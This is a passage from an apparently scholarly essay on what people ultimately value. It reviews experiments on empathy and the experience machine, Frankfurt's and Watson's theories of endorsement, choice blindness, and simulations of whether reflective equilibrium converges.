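Newer and larger studies support part of Batson's case. A preregistered 2018 study of 680 online participants confirmed the link between empathy and helping. But McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated the experiment about the lonely student with 280 undergraduates and found that only part of the pattern held. People who felt more empathy helped more, but neither telling them to imagine the other person's feelings nor telling them that others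 would know their decision significantly increased helping. *Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments with 1,188 people in total, in which manipulating empathy had no effect on how well they learned to benefit someone in need.

So it is less certain than it was in the 1990s that these instructions make people more likely to help. Perhaps kind people both feel more empathy and help more. This weakens Batson's claim about the *cause* of altruistic motives more than the case that people have them. The replication gives mixed evidence on whether people help to look good. Privacy made no significant difference to helping, but the researchers found evidence that people who make a point of showing others how moral they are tend to help in order to avoid disapproval.

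Most of these experiments offer people a way out of an unpleasant feeling, so they are weaker evidence about someone who helps because she enjoys believing she has done good. To test that motive, an experimenter would have to offer participants the belief without the good deed.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined offering a person a machine that could stimulate her brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She could choose a lifetime of experiences in advance, and once inside she would not know that they came from a machine. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to stay out to look after them.

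If people ultimately want only pleasant experiences, they should agree to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Most say they would not. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 84% refused. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, which used a shorter version, 71% refused.

Some of those who refused weren't answering Nozick's question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% seemed to add details of their own, such as the machine being frightening. But this can't explain the whole result. If we exclude both groups and keep everyone who accepted, about three quarters of the remaining participants refused.

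Others said they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers who use the machine to test theories of well-being treat these answers as a distortion, because the question is supposed to be about what is good for the person who plugs in. But the same answers are evidence about what people ultimately want. Someone who would give up a lifetime of bliss to meet her responsibilities seems to want something besides bliss, even if she has overlooked Nozick's assurance that nobody needs her.

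Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that gave people pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53%, perhaps partly because pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes. But the pill also left people in contact with their surroundings, so some of those who changed their answer may have objected to losing that contact rather than to artificial pleasure.

### Real things or familiar ones

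People who refuse the machine may just prefer the life they already have. De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing the scenario. He asked participants to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life so far in a machine, and whether they would like to leave it.

The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions. When participants heard nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. When they heard that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13% did. When they heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. (Writers sometimes quote the 13% as if it were the result of the reversed scenario in general, but it comes from the prison version.)

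A wish for reality and an attachment to the status quo both favour refusing in Nozick's scenario, but they conflict in the reversed one. If people cared only about reality, about 84% should have chosen it in the reversed scenario too, whereas if they cared only about the status quo, the figure should have been nearer 16%. In fact 54% chose an unspecified real life, about halfway between the two, which suggests that both motives influenced the choice. The comparison is rough, since De Brigard's samples were small and his participants did not know how pleasant their real lives would be.

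Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. He asked 82 students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. About 55% said the best thing Boris could do for himself was choose the machine for the rest of his life.

This shows that many people will trade reality for enough pleasure, but it doesn't show that they place no value on reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Seventy-three (90%) chose the real life.

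One problem with this study is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two options, and that only one of the 73 indicated in a written explanation that the choice made no difference. Another problem is that Boris gave up nothing for reality, so even a faint suspicion that it matters would be enough to decide a participant's answer. Together, the two studies suggest that most people give reality some weight, but they don't show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

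Boris's case also has respondents judge what is best for him, which is a different question from what they want for themselves. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it for good. Bias could explain this apparent inconsistency, but these people may also be considering only the stranger's welfare when they give advice, and everything they care about, including their families, when they decide for themselves.

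De Brigard's 2025 chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* still attributes people's reluctance to plug into the experience machine partly to status quo bias and risk aversion. If he is right, that would undermine Nozick's claim that people value reality, but it would not show that they want only pleasure. A woman who turns down a more enjoyable life because she is attached to her present one is still turning down pleasure. Her attachment may be an error, like a fear of flying that keeps someone from a holiday he would love. It may also be love for the particular people in her life, and it isn't obvious that she would be irrational to prefer them to more entertaining substitutes.

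### What the experiments leave standing

Defenders of the strong drive account can reply that people refuse the machine because the *thought* of plugging in is unpleasant. That is probably true of many people. Nozick asked readers to set this distress aside, but people who avoid the dentist show how hard it is to accept brief suffering for a later benefit. We would still have to explain why the thought is unpleasant. If a mother hates the idea of leaving her children for imitations, it is probably because she cares about her children, which was Feinberg's point about Lincoln. She refuses because the idea repels her, but it doesn't follow that her aim is to avoid that feeling.

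How strongly the evidence counts against the strong account depends on what satisfaction means. If it means pleasure or relief, the evidence is against the account. Most of Batson's high-empathy observers agreed to take shocks when they could have gone home, and most people say they would refuse a lifetime of pleasure in a tank. These findings don't refute the account outright, because a defender can always suggest a hidden selfish motive, but almost every experiment now requires a different one. If satisfaction means meeting bodily needs, the tank could presumably do that too, and most people still say they would refuse it. The separation of "wanting" from liking suggests a third reading, on which people are satisfied whenever they do what they feel drawn to do. No experiment could count against this reading, because whatever participants chose would satisfy them by definition.

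A drive theorist could instead say that only real friends satisfy a drive for friendship, which would explain why people refuse the machine. But satisfaction would then no longer be an inner state, and friendship could be one of the things a person ultimately wants.

The weak drive account is unaffected because it concerns where people's wants come from, not what they want. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued that people's refusal of the machine is compatible with hedonism because pleasure shapes how all their desires form. Even if he is right about how desires form, a desire that pleasure helped create can be for something other than pleasure.

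Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz make a similar point about altruism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Someone who is repeatedly rewarded for caring about others may end up with an ultimate desire for their welfare. Piccinini and Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism because the desire has a selfish source, but they still count it as altruism. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children of 18 months will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, without prompting or reward. The children may have an innate desire to help, or adults may have praised them for helping in the past, and the weak account is consistent with either explanation.

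The doctor may likewise have learned to be kind because kindness pleased her father. Suppose someone now offered her a free pill that would convince her for life that the strangers were well, on condition that she stopped sending them money. If she would refuse because they would still be ill, she values their welfare as more than a means to her own peace of mind, however she came to value it.

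## Which speaks for a person when an urge and a considered judgement conflict

Suppose a doctor wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't. The craving and the wish are both hers, so to find out what she values we have to decide whether her disapproval counts for more than the craving, and more generally whether endorsing a desire gives it authority.

Reflective equilibrium and Lewis's definition of valuing favour her disapproval over the urge. The strong drive account gives the disapproval no special standing, and a planner might favour either one.

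### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known case for endorsement. It rests on second-order desires, such as the doctor's wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act her *will*. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a *second-order volition*.

Some second-order desires are not volitions, because a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A physician who treats drug addicts, for example, might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, while remaining determined never to take the drug.

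Frankfurt then imagined three addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their craving. The *unwilling* addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The *wanton* addict may have the same two desires and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The *willing* addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it began to fade.

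According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict makes his desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving. That is why he can say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his. Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, but his argument extends naturally to terminal values. If endorsement determines what a person values, the willing addict values the drug's pleasures and the unwilling addict does not, even though both behave in exactly the same way.

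In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argued that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to act. "What it gives him is a problem", namely whether to accept the desire as his own or treat it as an intruder. He imagined a father who loves his son and suddenly feels a desire to kill him. Frankfurt thought the father has no reason at all to do so. He found it preposterous to say, as some philosophers would, that the father has a weak reason which much stronger reasons outweigh.

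The father's case is persuasive but extreme, because nothing else in him favours the killing. Frankfurt also accepted that people can make a desire their own in weary resignation, without approving of it. If so, a smoker who stops fighting her craving because she is tired may make it one of her values.

### A desire about a desire

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, pointed out that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. When the doctor wants her craving not to move her, she has added another desire to the conflict, and it isn't clear why that desire should settle it. She might not care whether her second-order desire wins. A third-order desire could support it, but the same question would arise about that one.

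Frankfurt had seen the difficulty and replied that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question remains about whether she endorses the desire at a still higher order. Watson thought this reply was arbitrary if it meant only that she refuses to consider higher-order desires. If the commitment is what makes the desire her own, the orders of desire are unnecessary, because she could commit herself directly to a course of action.

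Watson also thought that Frankfurt had the order wrong. On his view, people usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they would like to act on. The doctor wants to act on her desire to stop smoking because she has judged that she should stop.

Watson therefore distinguished wanting something from thinking it good. A woman bathing a screaming child may feel a sudden urge to drown it, though she places no value at all on doing so. People can also have lasting desires for things they don't value. A celibate man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil believes he loses nothing by abstaining, whereas one who thinks sex is worthwhile but that he will have a better life without it is giving something up.

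In Watson's terms, a person's *valuational system* consists of the ends and principles from which she judges what is best, and her *motivational system* consists of whatever moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, since we would doubt that she valued something if it never inclined her to act. She can disown any of her values, but only on the basis of her other values, so she can't disown them all at once.

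This lets Watson stop the regress. It shows that anyone who makes such judgements has some standpoint, but not that they care most about what they judge best.

### Three ways to stop

Frankfurt later replied to the regress with the idea of *wholeheartedness*. In a 1987 essay, he compared a person examining her desires to someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. He later described wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, meaning that one has no inclination to change them. This satisfaction is an absence of resistance rather than another desire, so it doesn't need to be endorsed in turn.

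That stops the regress. But checking a sum is likely to reveal an answer that was already correct, whereas on the constitutive reading there is no correct answer about what the doctor values until she finishes reflecting. A person can also feel no resistance for bad reasons. The woman who defers to her brothers may be wholehearted because it has never occurred to her to object.

Watson held that a person's values are the ends and principles she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. This again raises the question of which conditions make a person's judgement count. People can also value things they don't judge to be best. Watson conceded in 1987 that someone might wholly embrace an activity because it is thrilling, while thinking it a pity that it isn't the best thing to do.

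Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, gives an even harder case. Felicity is a philosophy professor who became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She later marries happily, loves her children, plays the piano expertly and gives money to the poor. Kelley uses the case to argue against Dorsey's theory of well-being, but it is also a problem for the idea that *valuing* something requires believing that it is good. Felicity seems to value her children as much as any other mother does, and it would be strange if her philosophical view prevented that.

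A defender could say, probably rightly, that Felicity still has ends she would stand up for, whatever she thinks of the word "good". But those ends then seem to come mostly from her attachments.

The third answer is that a person's plans and policies are part of what speaks for her. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) argues that they hold her thought and action together over time, which a passing desire doesn't do. He discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who can't say that either matters more. If the young man decides to stay and later changes his mind, each choice reflects something he values, so he governs himself at both moments. But he governs himself over time less fully than if he had stuck to his decision.

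Bratman distinguishes self-government from self-management. Ulysses successfully managed his conduct by having himself tied to the mast, but he wasn't governing himself while the sirens sang. The same might be true of a doctor who gives her cigarettes to a colleague before a night shift.

Plans are a sensible place to look for what a person has settled on. But if Sartre's student stays with his mother instead of joining the Free French, he may value the cause he gave up as much as before, so we can't tell from his plan which he values more. People can also settle on plans that go against their best feelings, as Huckleberry Finn did when he decided to turn Jim in.

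### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and his conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and afterwards he despises himself for being weak.

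The philosopher Jonathan Bennett described the scene in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck has no principle that favours helping Jim. He thinks he ought to turn Jim in, has decided to do it, and afterwards wishes he had followed his conscience. By Frankfurt's test, and apparently by Watson's, Huck's belief represents him and his sympathy is an obstacle. Yet most readers think the lie shows what he really cares about.

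Watson could reply that Huck's principle may be only a product of his upbringing. He gave the example of a man brought up to think that divorce is always wrong, who still feels a strong aversion to leaving his marriage after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying. The aversion sounds like conscience, but it comes only from his upbringing. Huck, however, still believes in his principle. And if an unexamined upbringing is enough to disqualify a belief, it will also disqualify many people's kindest convictions.

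Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that Huck deserves credit for what he does. On Arpaly's reading, weeks of living with Jim have taught Huck to see him as a person much like himself, and Huck acts on this perception although he couldn't put it into words. If he had lied only because armed strangers made him nervous, the lie would not reflect well on him. Arpaly and Schroeder proposed that an act reflects on a person more deeply the better its motives fit with the rest of her personality, and they did not automatically give priority to the motives she approves of.

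*Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) examines at length two of Arpaly's other examples, in which people succeed in following their judgement. In one, Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and is horrified. She doesn't ever want to act on her attraction to women, so on Frankfurt's theory the attraction isn't truly hers.

The other example starts from Christine Korsgaard's illustration of self-control, in which a person sees a piece of cake in the fridge, steps back from the desire to eat it, decides it isn't worth the calories and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly observed that a woman with severe anorexia, weighing under 85 pounds, could have exactly these thoughts. She would feel that her reason was choosing among her desires, but her friends could see that she was at the mercy of her emotions, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control.

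### Caring as reward

If endorsement doesn't show what people care about, their intrinsic desires might. Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) identifies caring about something with intrinsically desiring it, and relies on a theory of desire that Schroeder had set out ten years earlier. People usually recognise a desire by what someone does and what pleases her, but Schroeder thought that these are only typical effects of desires. In his view, intrinsically desiring a state of affairs consists in the brain treating it as a reward, so that representing it contributes to the signal from which the brain learns. This signal is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected.

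Suppose news of Jim's safety raises this signal in Huck even when it will bring him no praise or other benefit. On Schroeder's theory, Huck then wants Jim to be safe for its own sake, whatever he believes about property. The more the news contributes to the signal, the more he cares. He could be quite wrong about how much he cares, as people often are about what matters to them.

On this theory, the strength of an addict's motivation is a bad guide to what he cares about, since his "wanting" can grow without any increase in liking. Arpaly and Schroeder argued that addictive drugs act chemically on the brain's learning signal, so that the brain learns as though something very important to the addict had happened. His behaviour therefore makes him seem to care about the drug more than he does. This explanation doesn't depend on his disapproving of the urge.

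It is much less certain that the size of a learning signal measures how much anyone cares. Depression seems to blunt people's responses to reward, yet a depressed mother may care about her children as much as ever. Most of the evidence also comes from experiments with juice, food and money, which are very different from friendship or justice. The theory does handle some uncomfortable cases well. The violinist who wishes she didn't hope for her rival's breakdown probably does bear her rival some ill will, and it is more honest to count that as part of what she cares about than to deny that it is hers.

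### The good true self

Readers tend to sympathise with Huck's pity, Lynn's attraction to women and the unwilling addict's wish to stop. Only the addict's wish is a considered one, but most readers of philosophy approve of all three.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In a second study, they found that the answers depended on the observer's own moral values.

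Their third study used a conflict like Lynn's. In one version, a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but feels attracted to men. In another, he believes that it is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. People tended to see his true self in whichever side they agreed with, rather than consistently in his considered beliefs or in his feelings.

Nina Strohminger, Knobe and Newman reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that the true self people have in mind depends so heavily on the observer's values that scientists probably could not find it. Later work found the same belief in a good true self among participants in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

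Moral judgements also affect how people use the word "value". In a 2009 paper, Knobe and Erica Roedder described George, who believes that he should advance his own race at the expense of others but feels an unwanted pull towards racial equality. In a second version, he believes in racial equality but feels an unwanted pull towards advancing his own race. People were more willing to say that George values what he feels pulled towards when it was equality than when it was racial advantage.

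The ordinary concept of valuing may include a moral element, which would make it a poor guide to the question here, because a person's terminal values would then change with the observer. If it doesn't include one, people are making a mistake when they judge these cases. Either way, intuitions about Huck support Arpaly less than they seem to, and the same is true of Frankfurt and intuitions about the unwilling addict.

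One way to correct for this is to look at similar conflicts in which the morally better side loses. Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who urged SS officers to overcome their natural revulsion at mass murder. If Himmler really felt that revulsion too, he also had a conflict between sympathy and principle, but few people would say that deep down he valued his victims' lives. Arpaly and Schroeder can explain the difference without appealing to moral approval, because whatever sympathy Himmler had was weak compared with the desires that defeated it. Frankfurt can treat the two alike only by saying that Huck's sympathy was no more truly his own than Himmler's was.

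### Reasons made up afterwards

Endorsement would also lose some of its authority if people often invented it on the spot. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three of these times, he used sleight of hand to substitute the *rejected* face.

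The participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Independent raters found the participants' explanations of the swapped faces about as specific, emotional and confident as their explanations of real choices. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*.

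In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people would notice if their answers to moral questions were reversed. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with 12 statements, either general moral principles or positions on current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A hidden patch of paper on the survey form reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered. When the experimenter asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. More than half argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

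These experiments show that giving fluent reasons for a view is weak evidence that someone already held it. They don't show that people invent all their endorsements. Many participants noticed the changes, and most people care little about which of two strangers is prettier. A devoted father would probably reject an altered answer saying that his children didn't matter to him.

In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues tested the effect on political opinions. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers, and the false answers shifted their opinions for at least a week. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the answer they hadn't chosen. This is awkward for the constitutive reading of endorsement, because if sincere approval makes something a person's value, an experimenter may be able to give her a new value by altering her answers. A defender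 can require that the approval be informed, since these people were wrong about what they had said, but most people are wrong about some of the history of their convictions.

### Values that fit the rest of the person

On a view between Frankfurt's and Arpaly's, endorsement has authority only when it fits the rest of a person's psychology. Raibley begins from the theory that a person's life goes well when she realises her values through her own activity. In this theory, she values something when she has a stable, informed attitude in favour of it for its own sake, identifies with that attitude, and is guided by it in her feelings and decisions. Attitudes can meet these conditions to different degrees, so valuing also comes in degrees.

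Lynn and the woman with anorexia are problems for this theory, because it seems to imply that they benefit from doing what harms them. So is Claudia, an attorney Daniel Haybron described. She has plenty of wealth and status, which she prefers to happiness, but she is anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy as a teacher or a painter, but she has no regrets and wouldn't accept an ordinary income for any amount of happiness.

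Raibley agrees with the philosopher Hilary Kornblith that "there is no second-order magic", because a person can make the same mistakes in endorsing a desire as in forming it. Raibley thinks values matter instead for their practical role. They respond to a lot of information, a person can use them to plan, and they keep her going when things get difficult because they usually fit her emotions. Values that can't be made to fit her fixed drives and emotional responses lose some of their authority over what is good for her.

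Claudia might therefore be better off with different values. But that is a conclusion about her welfare, and she may still value wealth and status. Valerie Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias come closer to a claim about values themselves, holding that a goal isn't fully a person's value if it suits her emotional nature badly, because she can't stably identify with it. Raibley doubts this, since Lynn might go on rejecting her attraction for the rest of her life. That seems right, because people can be steadfast about things that make them miserable.

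Coherence also doesn't determine whether the judgement or the drive should change when they conflict. Raibley answers that the judgement should usually give way if the drive is fixed, which is sensible advice for Lynn but would be bad advice for someone with a lifelong urge to hurt people. Raibley could reply that such an urge would conflict with many of the person's other feelings, but this reply works only if the person has those feelings. The theory is still developing, and Raibley and Tiberius wrote a chapter on it, *Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good*, for a 2026 Oxford handbook.

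### Values and goodness

People may endorse some things because others have told them to. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth separates a person's values, which they find by noticing what they yearn for, from "Goodness", the messages people pass on about what everyone should value. Some of these messages help people to trust one another. Others seem designed to make children easier to manage. When the messages conflict with what someone yearns for, Wentworth thinks the yearning usually survives and the person becomes conflicted. For example, a gay man in a hostile society remains attracted to men but also becomes ashamed.

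One commenter objected that this leaves out norms people have made their own. A 12-year-old girl may love a style of dress she copied from older teenagers, and she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying. Wentworth agreed that the style is part of her values if it excites her in its own right, wherever she got it from. But if she really yearns for other people to like her, she values being liked, and the clothes are a means to that.

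Another commenter asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. Wentworth's view seems to imply that the sadist's values favour torture and that he should refrain only when it suits him. Wentworth largely accepted this, but added that the sadist would have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends. The commenter preferred to treat both yearnings and absorbed norms as possible sources of a person's real values, and to put off choosing between them until he had thought about it much more.

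The sadist's case depends on whether he is now appalled by what he enjoys or merely knows that others disapprove, which the example doesn't specify. If he is appalled, he has strong feelings on both sides, and learning one of them from other people doesn't make it less his. If he only knows that others disapprove, it is hard to find anything in him that values the animals' welfare.

By the same test, the doctor's disapproval of smoking is more than a rule she has picked up, because she fears the illnesses she treats, plans her evenings to avoid cigarettes and is pleased when she gets through a week without one. Huck's belief that he should return Jim is supported by little except guilt. This difference is a better reason to side with her judgement and against his than endorsement is, since both endorse what they believe. Her giving is less clear, because it depends on whether she is glad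 at the thought of the strangers getting well or only relieved to have done what the argument required.

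## Whether reflection leads a person to a single answer

If the doctor thinks about her giving for long enough, she may come to care about the strangers for their own sake, or she may decide that she was only obeying an argument. An account that defines her values as those she would hold after reflection gives a definite answer only if reflection would lead her to a single set of values. Reflective equilibrium and most forms of idealisation face this problem, but the drive account and the view that counts only what she already wants do not.

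Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguish two kinds of convergence. Reflection converges *within* a person if she would reach the same result from her present starting point however she reflected. It converges *between* people if they would reach the same result from different starting points. Philosophers have mostly worried about convergence between people, because they want to know whether reflective equilibrium can justify moral beliefs. For an account of terminal values, convergence within a person matters more. Such an account can allow two people to have different values, but if one person could reflect well and end up with either of two sets, we can't tell from the account which set is hers.

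### The order of the steps

Reflection is path-dependent if its result depends on the order of its steps. Suppose a listener wants to work out which music she values for its own sake. She takes a Bach cello suite as her model and counts any piece that differs from it in at most one of two respects: whether it is old or modern, and whether it is instrumental or sung. She has no strong feelings about a modern string quartet or a Schubert song, so she lets her rule decide. She never reverses a verdict. A modern song differs from the suite in both respects, but it moves her so much that she would rather change her model than leave it out.

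If she hears the quartet first, she accepts it. When she gets to the modern song, she needs a new model that is closer to it. The Schubert song would do, but choosing it would rule out the quartet she has already accepted, so she makes the quartet her model. She later rejects the Schubert song because it is both old and sung. If she hears the Schubert song first, the same reasoning leads her to keep it and reject the quartet.

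| | Bach suite | Modern quartet | Modern song | Schubert song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartet first | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Schubert first | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Her feelings, her original rule and the four pieces are the same in both cases. It would help if she were willing to revisit her verdicts, but she would still have to decide which one to give up. She could also relax her rule to allow two differences, and then every piece would count.

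### Simulated reflection

The formal model of reflective equilibrium allows less path dependence, because at each step the simulated person compares every available theory or set of commitments. But when two changes score equally well, the model picks one at random, and different picks can lead to different results.

In 2023, the philosopher Andreas Freivogel used the model to find out how often this happens. Freivogel generated 13,000 topics, each with seven sentences, their negations and a few random arguments connecting them. Each topic came with two random sets of initial commitments, making 26,000 set-ups. Whenever there was a tie, the program followed every branch.

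Reflection led to exactly one full equilibrium in 10,440 of the 26,000 set-ups (40%) and to several in 3,181 (12%). In the remaining 48%, it stopped at a position short of full equilibrium. These figures probably overstate how often reflection reaches full equilibrium, since Freivogel had searched for weights that made full equilibria common.

Different starting points led to the same result less often. In 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of those topics (27%).

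Two people who reach different positions may still be able to combine them without contradiction. Only 7% of the pairs of initial sets of commitments were compatible in this sense, compared with 31% of the pairs of final sets. Some of the increase came from reflection removing contradictions within individual sets, rather than bringing people closer together. Many of the random initial sets contradicted themselves, which made them incompatible with every other set.

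Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 topics. In a typical topic, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different positions. Reflection therefore eliminated most of the variety. But it didn't settle any question for everyone, because for every sentence in every topic, some starting point led to accepting it and another to rejecting it.

These simulations show that the method doesn't guarantee a single answer, even for a tireless reasoner who never makes a mistake. They can't be used to estimate how often real people would reach one, because the sentences had no content and the starting convictions were picked at random, unlike anyone's real convictions. Real topics are also much larger. A reconstruction of Thomson's article on trolley cases needs 25 sentences, which gives about 850 billion possible sets of commitments to compare at each step.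 Freivogel expects larger topics to produce more ties and so more end points. But a person's convictions usually support each other to some extent, which might lead different paths to the same end point.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the original model with three variants on topics of 12 to 18 sentences. In two of the variants, the simulated person changes only one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people think. As the topics grew, these two variants became less likely to end in a position with the highest possible score. In all four models, a rather low share of the end points were full equilibria. The results depended so much on the details of the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusions about how well the models perform. In their *Summary* chapter, they add that the topics were too small, and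 too similar in size, to give a solid basis for predictions about larger ones.

### Ten people who start alike

The listener in the earlier example follows a simplified version of the procedure modelled in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023). The simulated people in that model consider cases one at a time. Each person has intuitions about some of the cases and a rule, which consists of a model case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can suppress the intuition, change the model case, change the limit or put off the case.

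The simulations followed ten people who did not influence each other. When they began with different rules, they reached almost ten different equilibria on average. When they began with the same rule, they still tended to diverge, and having more intuitions made them diverge more, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule forced another choice. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts and the same number of intuitions, considered the cases in the same order, and agreed on which features mattered most, and even then it wasn't guaranteed.

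Baumgaertner and Lassiter were interested in communities, but their results also bear on whether one person's reflection converges. Ten people who start out exactly alike and never meet can also represent ten ways one person's reflection might go. On this reading, the model suggests that small early choices can greatly affect where she ends up.

The model may exaggerate that effect. Like the listener, the simulated people never reverse a verdict. This restriction is meant to ensure that everyone reaches *some* equilibrium, but it also prevents anyone from undoing an early choice that turned out badly. Most runs also used random intuitions, so there was no underlying outlook for reflection to uncover. When the intuitions followed a pattern, people agreed more often, but only if they had few intuitions.

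### Philosophers and the order of cases

Real people's judgements also depend on the order in which they consider cases. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two ways of saving the five people in a version of the trolley case, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to flip the switch, and for half of the respondents the other was to push a hiker into the vehicle's path.

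When the switch came first, 24% of respondents gave the two actions the same rating, compared with 45% when the push came first. Most of the difference came from ratings of the switch, which people rated as slightly good if they saw it first (3.2 on average) and slightly bad if they saw it second (4.2). The rest of the respondents read about dropping someone through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. Order had a similar effect on them: 46% gave equal ratings when the switch came first, and 70% did when it came second.

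Respondents were randomly assigned an order, so at least a fifth of them would presumably have answered differently on whether pushing is worse if they had seen the cases in the other order. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when the switch case came first and 56% when it came second. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected.

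The researchers also told half of the respondents to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* on Daily Nous, later work has confirmed the order effects among philosophers.

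A minute or two of thought is far from reflective equilibrium, so these results don't show that the order of the cases would still affect the judgment of a philosopher who had spent a year on the problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still suspect that people with enough expertise would not be swayed, although they found no evidence of this. People's views on general principles may also be more stable than their verdicts about cases. In an earlier study, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. In this study, 59% accepted it after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second, which is no real difference.

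The results do raise a problem about where reflection starts. If someone's initial commitments include a verdict on the switch case, that verdict may depend on something as trivial as the order in which two questions were asked. In Freivogel's simulations, similar starting points tended to lead to similar results, so a difference in one verdict might well disappear. But the account works only if the difference does disappear or there is a reason to prefer one of the two starting points.

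### Students and the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a field experiment, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, to test how discussing a moral argument affects people in their ordinary lives afterward. They divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video about factory farming. The other did the same with an article and video about giving to charity.

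The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

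So an argument can change what people do as well as what they say, though the experiment had weaknesses. Students were not assigned to groups fully at random, and all the instructors of the meat classes were vegetarians. Students' opinions were also only weakly related to their purchases (correlation of −0.13). Some may have bought less meat because the video disgusted them or because vegetarianism now seemed more normal, without changing their minds about animals.

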